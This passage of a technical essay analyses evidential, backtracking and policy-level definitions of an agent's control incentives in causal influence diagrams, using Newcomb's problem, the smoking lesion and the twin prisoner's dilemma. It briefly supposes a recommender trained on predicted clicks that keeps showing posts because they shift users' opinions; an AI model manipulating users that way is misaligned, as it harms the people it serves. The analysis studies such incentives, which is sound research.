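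The total can be 0 even when the evidence is strong. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, before we learn what the traveller does, Death is equally likely to go to either city. Staying and fleeing each have a spurious effect of −4.9, because each is evidence that Death will be waiting. The difference between them is therefore 0, even though Death's destination matters to the choice.

Zhang and Bareinboim define the spurious effect differently and avoid this last problem. In Newcomb's problem, their definition starts with what people who took both boxes would have received if they had taken one. This is $10,000 on average, because their opaque box is usually empty. Subtracting the $990,000 that people who took one box actually receive on average gives −$980,000. The same calculation for Death in Damascus gives 9.8. These values match the results of conditional substitution for the prediction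 and for Death's destination, but they describe all the common causes together, so the question of how to divide them remains.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

The last candidate keeps the nested counterfactual U_{X_d} from the instrumental control incentive but changes what "would have had" means. Judea Pearl's firing squad example illustrates the two readings. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. If we imagine an intervention that stops only the first rifleman from shooting, the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we instead keep all the causal laws, the first rifleman could have held his fire only if the captain had given no signal, which means the court had given no order. The prisoner would then be alive. Counterfactuals of the second kind are called backtracking because they change the causes of the event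 we suppose to be different.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a general method for calculating backtracking counterfactuals. It uses two copies of the noise terms, u for the actual world and u* for the imagined one. It adds a backtracking conditional, P_B(u* | u), which specifies how likely each imagined setting is given the actual one. We condition on what happened in the actual world and on what we suppose in the imagined one, then calculate the remaining variables in the imagined world from the unchanged causal laws.

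Applied to incentives, the nested counterfactual then has two steps:

1. Suppose that the agent had chosen d', and backtrack to find the value X* that X would have had.
2. Return to the actual world, where the agent does d, and force X to take the value X*.

X has an incentive if the second step changes expected utility. Upstream variables can now differ in the first step, so the definition no longer automatically rules out incentives on the lesion and the prediction.

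The answer depends on the backtracking conditional. Suppose 90% of people follow their genes, meaning that they smoke exactly if they have the lesion, and the other 10% do the opposite. Consider an abstainer without the lesion. If this person had smoked, either they would have had the lesion or they would have gone against their genes. The probability of the lesion in the imagined world could be any of the following:

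- 0.9, if we redraw all the noise from its prior probabilities, so that the actual world makes no difference.
- 0.84, if each noise term keeps its actual value with probability 0.9 and we otherwise redraw it, as in an earlier model by Lucas and Kemp.
- 0, if we insist that the person's genes could not have been different.

Redrawing everything turns backtracking into ordinary conditioning and reproduces the evidential agent's own figures of −80 for the lesion and −980,000 for the prediction. The figure for the blood test is 0, because forcing its result changes nothing. But von Kügelgen and colleagues call redrawing everything extreme, and it fails the evidence test. Vassend's computer works when a component matches a hidden state, as it does 90% of the time. If its owner chooses only the colour of the desktop wallpaper, that choice is no evidence about the component. But redrawing the component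 independently of the hidden state makes the two match only half the time, so the probability that the computer works falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the owner would appear to have an incentive on the component.

A more selective choice avoids this by redrawing only the noise behind the decision and its hidden causes, and keeping all other noise the same in both worlds. We also don't redraw the noise behind any cause that affects the decision only through something the agent observes. Otherwise, redrawing the weather behind Mr Jones's forecast could leave his neighbour with an umbrella that no longer suits the actual weather. If Mr Jones cares whether the neighbour gets wet, he would then appear to have a control incentive on the umbrella.

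The table compares the results for the examples. In the first column, 0 means that there is no instrumental control incentive.

| Variable | Instrumental control | Conditional substitution | Mixed version | Selective backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's prediction | 0 | −980,000 | −980,000 | −980,000 |
| Lesion | 0 | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| Coin worth $500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood test | 0 | −31.2 | 0 | 0 |
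| Transmitted text | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Selective backtracking passes the reduction test exactly, because if the decision has no hidden causes, only its own noise differs between the worlds, and X* is the value X would have had under do(D=d'). It also gives 0 to every variable that doesn't affect utility, since the second step forces X and leaves the agent's act alone. It does less well on the evidence test. If two variables share a hidden cause with the act, and utility depends on whether they match, redrawing one of them can break the match even when the act is only very weak evidence about either. We also chose which noise to redraw so that the examples would come out right, which is a weaker justification than an independent principle.

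The definition requires a function for the decision that includes its hidden causes, and an influence diagram doesn't supply one. It also combines backtracking in the first step with an intervention in the second. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a way to combine the two by adding a switch to each causal law that either leaves the law in force or replaces it with a constant. They describe this as a first attempt.

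The definition can't leave out the intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking counterfactuals alone cannot reveal causal structure. If X and Y are always equal, the counterfactuals are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Without the intervention, the definition could not distinguish a perfectly accurate blood test from the lesion.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gets backtracking without a special conditional, by choosing which possible state counts as closest to the actual one. This choice can make a marker count as a cause. In the paper's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. If Suzy also doesn't throw in the closest state where Billy doesn't throw, Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

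Backtracking also shares the evidential rule's difficulty with acts of probability zero. If a program's code makes it take one box whatever the noise is, it doesn't take both boxes in any imagined world, so we can't look up what the prediction would be if it did. We could suppose that the code had been different, but this would change the program's decision rule as well as its act.

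## Detecting evidential control incentives from a graph

The mixed definition multiplies how much the act reveals about a variable X by how much X affects utility. If the graph forces either factor to be zero, X can't have an evidential control incentive, whatever the probabilities are. An analyst could therefore look for these incentives by tracing paths in the graph, as with the four existing incentives. The test below is a new, unpublished proposal.

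### The test

An ordinary influence diagram is not enough, because every arrow into the decision D comes from something the agent observes. The graph must also show the hidden causes of the act, and we have to mark which parents of D the agent observes. X can then have an evidential control incentive only if it meets two conditions:

1. The evidence condition: the agent does not observe X, and X is d-connected to D given everything the agent does observe.
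2. The influence condition: a directed path leads from X to a utility node without passing through D.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction meets both conditions because the agent's predisposition links the prediction to the choice, and an arrow leads from the prediction to the money. The coin worth $500 fails the evidence condition because its only path to the choice runs through the money, an unobserved collider. The existing tests couldn't distinguish the coin from the prediction. If both boxes are transparent, the prediction also fails the evidence condition.

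For variables downstream of D, the test reduces to the existing test for an instrumental control incentive, which requires a directed path from D through X to utility. The agent can't observe the effects of its act before acting, so nothing blocks the directed path from D to such a variable, and the evidence condition always holds. If the agent observes every cause of its decision, no upstream variable meets the evidence condition, and the two tests agree exactly.

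We can use these two conditions to check whether earlier results carry over to evidential agents. In *MONA*, the agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards. These come too late to affect the reward and approval that the agent is optimising, so they also fail the influence condition, even if they share hidden causes with the act. An earlier variable, such as the overseer's opinion of the agent, could still meet both conditions.

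### Proof of soundness

Let o be what the agent has observed. For an act d and an alternative d', the mixed definition uses the sum

Σₓ E[U_{x,d,o} | o] × [P(x | d', o) − P(x | d, o)].

Here U_{x,d,o} is the utility that would result if we set X to x and D to d while keeping the agent's observations as they are. The formula in the previous section didn't specify what happens to the observations when we change X, but the proof depends on holding them fixed.

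If X fails the evidence condition, each bracket is 0. Either X is d-separated from D given the observations, so P(x | d', o) = P(x | d, o) for every x, or the agent observes X and so knows its value whatever it does.

Suppose instead that X fails the influence condition. Any directed path from X to utility then passes through D. Since we hold D at d, U_{x,d,o} is the same for every x under every setting of the noise, by a lemma on causal irrelevance that *Agent Incentives* also uses. Let c be its expected value. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the sum is c × (1 − 1) = 0.

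In both cases the sum is 0 for every pair of acts, so there is no incentive.

The proof assumes that every act has positive probability given the observations and that the graph contains every hidden cause of the act. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from the lesion to smoking will wrongly conclude that there is no evidential control incentive on the lesion. If the agent is unsure of the probabilities themselves, the graph also needs a node for that uncertainty.

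### Four small graphs

Each of these graphs also has an arrow from the decision to utility, D → U, for the pleasure of smoking.

The smoking lesion problem has the fork structure D ← L → U. The lesion L is d-connected to smoking and causes the harm, so it meets both conditions. With the original statistics, the sum is −80.

If the agent can see whether it has the lesion, L fails the evidence condition. The incentive disappears, and the agent smokes.

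We now add the blood test T to the original fork, with an arrow L → T and no arrows out of T. Smoking is evidence of a positive result, but no directed path leads from T to utility, so T fails the influence condition.

A new arrow would change that. Suppose an insurer charges the agent 20 units after a positive result. Smoking raises the probability of a positive result from 0.18 to 0.82, so the sum for T is −20 × 0.64 = −12.8. The sum for the lesion changes from −80 to −92.8, because the lesion now also does harm through the insurer's charge. Adding the two sums would count that harm twice.

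In the fourth graph, D ← A → O ← L → U, the agent observes O. Suppose the lesion no longer influences who smokes but causes a cough, O. An allergy, A, also causes a cough and puts people off smoking. Half the population has the lesion and, independently, half has the allergy. Everyone with either condition coughs, and nobody else does. Only 10% of people with the allergy smoke, compared with 90% of those without it.

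An agent that doesn't know whether it has a cough learns nothing about the lesion from smoking. It expects −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so it smokes. If it notices a cough, something must have caused it. Smoking is evidence against the allergy, and therefore evidence that the lesion is responsible. The probability of the lesion is 10/11, or about 0.91, if the agent smokes and 10/19, or about 0.53, if it abstains. Smoking is now worth 10 − 90.9 = −80.9 and abstaining −52.6, so the agent abstains. The sum for the lesion is

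−100 × (0.909 − 0.526) = −38.3.

Observing the cough creates an incentive, even though observing the lesion removed one. A designer therefore can't assume that giving an evidential agent more information will make its act weaker evidence.

There is no incentive to control the allergy, because every directed path from it to utility passes through the decision. Holding the observations fixed matters here. If we set the allergy first and then conditioned on the cough, the sum for the allergy would also be −38.3, because someone who coughs without an allergy must have the lesion. But curing the allergy would not affect the lesion.

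| Graph | Variable | Evidence condition | Influence condition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D ← L → U | Lesion | Yes | Yes | −80 |
| The same, with L observed | Lesion | No | Yes | 0 |
| D ← L → U, with L → T | Blood test | Yes | No | 0 |
| D ← A → O ← L → U, with O observed | Lesion | Yes | Yes | −38.3 |
| The same | Allergy | Yes | No | 0 |

### The completeness gap

As it stands, the test is incomplete because some graphs meet the conditions but have no model with the incentive. In the graph D ← X → O → U, where the agent observes O, X meets both conditions but affects utility only through O, which the agent already knows. For example, if the agent has seen its blood test and cares only about the insurer's charge, further evidence about the lesion can't change what it expects to pay.

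We can repair this by requiring the directed path in the influence condition to avoid everything the agent observes, as well as D. The soundness proof still works, because it already holds the observations fixed.

An incentive requires more than dependence, so completeness does not follow from the theorem, restated in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that d-connected variables are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph. Suppose X can be −1, 0 or 1, and utility equals X. If the agent does d, X is certain to be 0. If it does d', X is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The act is strong evidence about X, but the expected value of X is 0 either way, and so is the sum. The completeness proof for value of information in *Agent Incentives* had to overcome the same difficulty.

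The model also has to make X affect utility while the act remains evidence about X. This is harder if the two paths share nodes. The simplest way to carry an effect along a path is for each variable to copy the one before it. But if the agent observes a copy of X, it knows X, and its act provides no further evidence about X.

A completeness proof would therefore have to construct, for every graph that passes the repaired test, a model in which three things are true:

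- X remains uncertain after the agent has made its observations.
- The act shifts the expected value of X, and not just its distribution.
- That shift reaches utility without passing through anything the agent observes.

The hidden-sign model from *Agent Incentives* suggests how to build one. In the fourth graph, let A and L each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let O be their product. The act matches A 90% of the time, and utility is equal to L. An agent that observes a product of +1 knows that L and A are the same. Choosing +1 instead of −1 raises the probability that L is +1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so the sum is 1.6. If the observed product is −1, the sum is −1.6. If the path has several colliders, the agent multiplies the observed products together. Where two paths share a node, that node can carry a separate sign for each path, while the observed nodes contain only products. This construction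 appears to work for every graph that passes the repaired test, but this is a sketch, not a full proof.

The sketch also assumes that we can freely choose how likely each act is given its hidden causes. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose an agent makes two decisions that both affect utility, and may or may not remember the first when it makes the second. The memory passes the graphical test for value of information but is worthless, because the agent can plan to make the first decision in a fixed way. Similarly, if the agent always follows the evidential rule and has no other source of variation, its observations determine its act, so the hidden causes have no influence and the correlation disappears. The test in this section can be complete only for models that allow the agent's beliefs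 about its own act to differ from what the rule prescribes.

### How often a possible incentive is real

Even a complete test would guarantee only that each graph it flags has at least one model with the incentive. Everitt and colleagues thought in 2019 that one could probably adapt an older result about d-separation to show that models without the incentive are rare.

Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995, proved that if we draw the probabilities for a graph at random from any smooth distribution, the chance that two d-connected variables turn out to be independent is zero. This is because an independence not guaranteed by the graph requires the probabilities to solve a polynomial equation. Unless the equation is trivial, its solutions take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a page. *Are Bayesian networks typically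 faithful?* (2024) similarly shows, without assuming a particular parametric form, that distributions with accidental independences never fill even a small region.

The argument should carry over to the mixed definition, because the sum in that definition is also built from the model's probabilities by adding, multiplying and dividing. One model with an incentive would show that the equation "sum = 0" doesn't hold for every model. Almost every model with the same graph and possible values would then have the incentive, as long as the noise terms are rich enough to produce any probabilities.

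This would not make the incentive large. Meek points out that the practical difficulty in learning graphs from data probably comes from near violations, where a dependence exists but is very weak. An incentive can likewise exist but be too small to affect the choice, as with the weaker lesion statistics. People also don't choose probabilities at random when they design something. For example, a predictor that deliberately guesses by tossing a coin makes the sum for its prediction exactly zero.

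### Graphs with the same probabilities

Both conditions depend on the directions of the arrows, which an agent's probabilities don't always determine. Chickering (2013), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, a paper from 1995, starts from Verma and Pearl's theorem that two graphs can represent exactly the same distributions if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked parents. Chickering adds that reversing a single arrow X → Y doesn't change which distributions a graph can represent if Y's parents are exactly X and X's own parents. A series of such reversals turns any graph into any equivalent one.

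In the smoking lesion, arrows link all three pairs among smoking, the lesion and utility. The graph therefore has no colliders with unlinked parents, so any acyclic arrangement of the arrows fits the same probabilities. One such arrangement reverses the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so that smoking causes the lesion.

| | Lesion causes smoking | Smoking causes lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion given smoking | 0.9 | 0.9 |
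| Probability of the lesion given abstaining | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evidential agent's choice | Abstain | Abstain |
| Conditional substitution for the lesion | −80 | −80 |
| Causal agent's choice | Smoke | Abstain |
| Instrumental control incentive on the lesion | 0 | −80 |

The evidential agent makes the same choice, for the same reason, whether the lesion is upstream of the act or an effect of it. A definition that uses only conditional probabilities must also give the same result in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues rely on this indifference to causal direction when they first draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the choice to the prediction, which they note isn't causal. An analyst looking for causal influence can't use that graph, although an evidential agent can.

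The mixed definition needs the correct graph because it includes an intervention on X. As Everitt, Leike and Hutter note, the do-operator has no meaning for a distribution without a causal graph. That is why reversing the arrow between the lesion and the protein changed the protein's result.

In some graphs, the probabilities do determine which way the relevant arrows point. In the cough example, the cough is a collider between the allergy and the lesion, and utility is a collider between smoking and the lesion. Neither pair is joined by an arrow, so every equivalent graph must keep both colliders, and both of the lesion's arrows must point away from it. The lesion therefore can't be an effect of smoking, provided that no independence in the data is accidental.

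*Agent Incentives* shows in its appendix that graphs with the same probabilities can have different incentives. In one example, a decision affects X, and both affect utility. Suppose X always copies the decision. If we then remove the arrow from X to utility and let utility depend on the decision alone, the joint distribution stays the same under every policy. But the new graph no longer has an instrumental control incentive on X, although X does in fact affect utility. The appendix's other pair of graphs is the example in which reversing an arrow hides a response incentive.

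*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines cause and effect relative to the decisions available, and all four graphs meet this weaker standard. Requiring a fully causal graph solves the problem for a causal agent. With an evidential agent, the correct graph improves the analyst's description of the world but doesn't help predict the agent's choice.

An analyst who needs to know the directions of the arrows can learn them from experiments. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) gives the condition for two graphs to remain indistinguishable after a set of interventions. They must agree on the direction of every arrow between a variable that the experimenters set and one that they left alone. Randomly assigning people to smoke or not would therefore distinguish the two lesion graphs. MacDermott and colleagues add that in Newcomb's problem, the experimenters would have to assign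 the choices from outside the system so that the predictor could not foresee them.

An agent's preferences about interventions can also reveal which causal directions it believes in. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives conditions under which such preferences determine a unique graph with arrows from cause to effect. An evidential agent's refusal to smoke is compatible with both lesion graphs. But if the agent also opposes a ban on cigarettes because the ban wouldn't change how many people have the lesion, it must believe that smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

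## Treating the policy as the thing chosen

Taking one box can't put money in it, because the predictor has already acted. But a predictor that is right 99% of the time must have detected something about how the agent makes decisions, and this policy may well have existed before the prediction. If we treat the policy as the thing the agent chooses, the prediction becomes an effect of the choice. The existing definition of a control incentive might then cover the prediction without any evidential definitions.

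### Graphs that include the decision rule

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give every variable in a causal graph an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its other parents. An ordinary variable's mechanism is its table of probabilities, while a decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which maps observations to acts. We write Π for the rule as a variable and π for a particular rule.

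Arrows can also run between mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on ice that can go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that tries to go right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns about it, the mouse will go left instead. An arrow therefore leads from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's policy. The paper uses this kind of dependence to define agents: a system counts as one if it would change its policy when its acts began to have different effects.

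When there are several agents, changing someone's rule can have different results from changing their acts. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, half the workers are lazy, and a firm can see only whether a worker has a degree. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff. University subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Now suppose a lottery gives each worker a 50% chance of going. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires only graduates, and workers get 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75 on average. If the firm knows, it realises that a degree is no longer a sign of hard work, so its best policy is to hire everyone, and workers get 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average.

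MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem in the same way. The agent's rule influences both its choice and the mechanism behind the prediction:

choice ← Π → prediction mechanism → prediction

Arrows also lead from the choice and the prediction to the money. Suppose the agent's rule is to take both boxes. If someone forces it to take only one box after the prediction, the million is there with probability 0.01, and the agent expects $10,000. If someone instead changes its rule to taking one box before the prediction is made, it expects $990,000.

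### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to compare evidential and causal decision theory with functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent that treats its choice as settling the logical fact of what its decision function outputs, whereas a causal agent treats its choice as settling only the physical fact of what its body does. The functional agent therefore chooses how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave, including copies of itself and simulations that a predictor runs.

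Each theory comes in two versions. An agent that updates on its observations picks the act with the highest value of one of these:

- Evidential: E[U | D=d, observations]
- Causal: E[U | do(D=d), observations], in a graph of physical causes
- Functional: E[U | do(D=d), observations], in a graph of logical causes

An updateless agent picks the rule with the highest value of one of these:

- Evidential: E[U | Π=π]
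- Causal: E[U | do(Π=π)], in a graph of physical causes
- Functional: E[U | do(Π=π)], in a graph of logical causes

The familiar evidential and causal agents are the updating versions, while functional decision theory is normally updateless.

The evidential agent conditions, while the causal and functional agents intervene. The causal and functional formulas contain the same symbols and differ only in what the arrows in the graph mean. To make any of the three agents updateless, we replace the act with the rule and stop conditioning on the observations. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary. An agent that chose a rule but still conditioned on what it had seen would almost always behave as if it were choosing an act. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to before seeing anything.

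The table gives their verdicts for Newcomb's problem and for the twin prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updating | One box | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | Cooperate |
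| Causal, updateless | One box | Defect |
| Functional, updateless | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem, choosing a rule instead of an act changes the causal agent's answer but not the evidential agent's. The agent observes nothing before it acts, so if it always follows its rule, the rule and the act are evidence for the same things. If the agent sees something first, for example because both boxes are transparent, evidential reasoning about rules and about acts can give different answers.

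### The control criterion for rules

We can now restate the instrumental control incentive with the rule in place of the act. Let X_π be the value that X would have under do(Π=π). A variable X has a policy-level control incentive if, for every optimal rule π*, some alternative rule π makes a difference:

E_π*[U_{X_π}] ≠ E_π*[U]

Here a rule is optimal if it has the highest expected utility under do(Π=π).

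In Newcomb's problem, the optimal rule is to take one box, with expected winnings of $990,000. To test the prediction, we first set the rule to taking both boxes, so that the predictor expects both with probability 0.99. We then restore the original rule but keep that prediction. The agent still takes one box, but it finds the million with probability only 0.01, so its expected winnings are $10,000. The difference is −$980,000, the same figure the evidential definitions gave for the prediction.

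The graphical test becomes a search for a directed path Π → … → X → … → U. This policy-level test is also new, but the soundness proof in *Agent Incentives* applies to it unchanged. The completeness construction should also work if the rules "always 0" and "always 1" replace the acts 0 and 1, and the mechanisms on the path copy values as the variables do.

Mechanisms can form a loop when the agent chooses its rule based on how the predictor works and the predictor's method depends on the agent's rule. The intervention do(Π=π) breaks this loop by removing all the arrows into the rule.

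Kenton and colleagues give an independent reason for including mechanisms. They conclude that an analyst can trust the existing graphical tests only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. Newcomb's problem violates this condition, and so may the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. Suppose developers train the click predictor on records of users who had already seen earlier posts. In the panda example, it would predict 2 clicks for five panda posts, not the 0.66 they would bring from someone whose opinions stayed the same, so the recommender would go on showing pandas. If panda posts stopped changing people's opinions, a retrained predictor would give 0.66, and the recommender would switch to cats. Its policy therefore depends on how its posts influence users, although the ordinary diagram shows no incentive to influence them.

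The policy-level test can also flag incentives that an agent doesn't act on. A causal agent that chooses one act at a time still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whatever paths lead out of its rule. Kenton and colleagues describe a graph in which an agent can influence its utility only through its rule. For example, suppose a bakery bakes fresh bread one day a week, and a customer chooses a day to visit without seeing what is in the oven. Baking on a particular Friday doesn't affect whether the customer comes that day. But if the customer knows that the bakery always bakes on Fridays, the bakery's rule influences the customer's rule, and through it the bakery's income. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't exploit such paths, and leave open which agents would learn to do so.

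If the agent adopts its rule only after the prediction is made, the test shows no influence on the prediction, and neither does Spohn's argument for taking one box.

### When something else shapes the rule

If an agent's rule and observations settle what it does, and the lesion affects nothing it observes, the lesion can influence whether it smokes only by influencing the rule. Sjölander notes that one can model this by adding an arrow from the lesion to the decision theory that a person follows. In a mechanised graph, we get

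harm ← lesion → Π → smoking.

Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it adopt a rule of smoking, and that the payoffs are the same as before. Changing somebody's rule doesn't change their genes, so under do(Π=π) the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5. No directed path leads from the rule to the lesion, so there is no policy-level control incentive. The updateless causal agent therefore smokes, like its updating counterpart.

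The updateless evidential agent conditions on its policy, so it gets the same −80 for smoking and −10 for abstaining as before, and abstains. Replacing acts with policies changes what the agent chooses between, but it still treats its choice as evidence. To capture this agent's incentive, we would have to define the evidential incentives over policies too. For example, replacing d with π in the mixed definition gives −80 for the lesion.

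The result would be different if the lesion sometimes made people smoke regardless of their rule. Smoking would still be evidence of the lesion, but adopting a rule of smoking would not, so the updating evidential agent might abstain while the updateless one adopted the rule.

Newcomb's problem can contain the same structure as the lesion problem. In Sjölander's model, some of the facts that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education, may influence the agent's decision theory. Others, such as eye movements and neural activity, may be effects of it. If somebody changes the agent's decision theory, the prediction can change only through facts of the second kind. Sjölander shows that if switching from one-boxing to two-boxing raises the probability of a two-box prediction by Δ, two-boxing does better on average whenever Δ is less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With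 prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001.

The policy-level incentive on the prediction is worth Δ × $1,000,000. A predictor can therefore be 99% accurate without creating this incentive, if all its accuracy comes from causes of the agent's rule. An evidential agent that can't observe those causes would still take one box. For that agent, the policy-level test gives the right answer only if the rule affects the prediction.

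### The twins and logical causation

Suppose the agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma are the two copies of a deterministic program that can each send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for themselves. Each copy's rule is the result of compiling the same source code, which gives a fork:

Π ← source code → twin's rule

In this graph, an intervention on Π is like a technician altering the program on one machine after it has compiled, while the other machine runs as before. No directed path leads from the first program's rule to its twin's act, so that act has no policy-level control incentive, and the updateless causal agent takes the $1,000.

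The functional agent draws the graph differently. It thinks of an intervention on Π as changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, so its rule now determines its twin's:

Π → twin's rule → twin's act → money

There is now a directed path. The best rule is to send, which brings the agent $1,000,000. If the twin instead acted as it would under a rule of taking, the agent would get nothing, a difference of −$1,000,000.

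The evidential agent doesn't have to decide between these graphs. Sending is evidence that the twin sends in both of them, so it sends.

The table compares the control incentives with the result of applying the mixed evidential definition to rules. The lesion figure is in units of utility, and the others are in dollars.

| Variable | Control through the act | Control through the rule | Evidence from the rule |
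|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's prediction, as an effect of the rule | 0 | −980,000 | −980,000 |
| Lesion that shapes the rule | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| Twin's act, physical graph | 0 | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Twin's act, logical graph | 0 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

An analyst would need a way to find out which logical arrows exist before relying on the logical graph. Kenton and colleagues point out that a causal model presupposes a procedure for measuring each variable and another for setting it. For physical mechanisms, such procedures exist at least in principle. An analyst can measure the mouse's rule by watching many trials after the mouse has finished learning. MacDermott and colleagues suggest learning the effects of different rules by assigning them at random to similar agents and recording how the agents do.

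Nobody has described a comparable experiment for logical causes. If a deterministic program outputs "send", supposing that it outputs "take" everywhere leads to a contradiction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the question of which laws of logic would then fail and how their failure would affect other logical statements, but leaves open whether such questions are meaningful. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that without something like a formal theory of logical causality, functional agents can't yet find out what they need to know, even in principle.

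This matters when the two rooms don't contain identical copies. Suppose the second room contains a program in another language that somebody has proved always gives the same answer, or a rough imitation that gives the same answer 95% of the time. We can measure both correlations by running the programs, but we can't determine by measurement whether to draw a logical arrow between the programs.

The arrow's direction is also a problem. MacDermott and colleagues draw it from the agent's rule to its twin's because they model the situation from the agent's point of view. By the same reasoning, the twin would draw it the other way. An outside analyst has no reason to prefer either direction, and drawing both arrows creates a loop. The logical graph may help one agent deliberate, but a third party can't use it to read both agents' incentives.

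An ordinary physical path exists if the choice is made earlier. A developer who edits the source code before it goes to the two machines changes both rules, and so has a control incentive on both acts. This requires no logical causation, but the incentive is the developer's rather than either copy's.

### Is evidential choice of policies enough?

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is "probably an adequate substitute" for functional decision theory, for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems. The updateless theory makes the same choices in their examples but needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each rule. In their view, the two theories seem to differ only in cases that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

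Some training methods fit this suggestion well. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), black-box policy search, which includes evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, looks for the policy with the highest expected return conditional on that policy. This is the updateless evidential formula. But the search procedure itself sets each policy it tries. If nothing hidden influences which policies it tries, conditioning on a policy gives the same answer as intervening on it, for the same reason that the two kinds of agent agree in an ordinary influence diagram.

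The formula's success here is therefore not evidence that the system reasons evidentially, because an updateless causal analysis that treats the training process as the chooser would predict the same policies. Kenton and colleagues recommend a similar view for a different reason. A trained policy that no longer learns won't adapt when its acts begin to have different effects, whereas the training process would have produced a different policy if the effects had been different. If training puts the same policy into both twins, the choice of policy physically causes both acts, so the policy-level test finds the path without any logical arrows.

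Other training methods don't fit the formula at all. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on agents that learn the value of each act. When the environment depends on their policy, these agents can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem isn't ratifiable, so they can't learn to do it reliably, even though it is the best policy.

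The suggestion is most useful for a system that reasons about its own copies after training. Its decision has no physical effect on theirs, and the evidential formula explains, without relying on an undefined kind of causation, why it might cooperate. But such a system could also face a version of the lesion problem. Suppose hurried developers tend to produce agents with careless rules and to leave out safeguards that would benefit the agents. A careless rule saves effort and has no effect on the safeguards. The updateless evidential agent may still choose a careful rule because it is a sign that the safeguards exist, while the functional agent would choose the careless rule to save effort.

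The statistics in this example are as ordinary as those in a medical study, since somebody could collect them by examining many projects. Sjölander's doubt about the original lesion still partly applies. If every agent chose its rule by the same formula and with the same beliefs, the developers' haste could not affect the rule. But trained systems get their rules partly from accidents of training, so this case is harder to dismiss than the lesion was for MacDermott and colleagues.

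The formula also needs a positive probability for every rule the agent considers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* warns that an agent that evaluates policies by conditioning on its own output runs into the problem of events with probability zero. In practice, choosing among rules makes this worse because there are so many of them. With two possible acts and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible situations and 2^1,024 deterministic rules. Nobody could estimate the value of each by watching similar agents, so the agent would have to rely on assumptions about which rules resemble each other.

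Even where the formula predicts an agent's choices correctly, it doesn't identify the agent's incentives, because an analyst needs the physical graph as well as the probabilities to distinguish the lesion from a marker such as the blood test.

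## Observation and response incentives when the act is evidence

The definitions proposed so far concern what an agent has reason to control, but treating its acts as evidence also changes what it has reason to know. In an ordinary influence diagram, an agent never expects to lose by observing one more variable, because it can ignore what it sees, whereas an evidential agent may expect to lose a great deal from the same observation.

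### Looking into the box

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The experimenter warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people given this option.

Once the evidential agent has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Because it knows this beforehand, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time it expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it takes one box without looking. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed, whereas the causal agent neither gains nor loses by looking.

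In a variant called transparent Newcomb, the agent can't avoid seeing what the boxes contain. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in one box if and only if it expected the agent to take just that box on seeing the money. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the prediction to the choice and let the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule. If it depended on the choice itself, the graph would contain a loop. The evidential agent takes both boxes and again expects $11,000.

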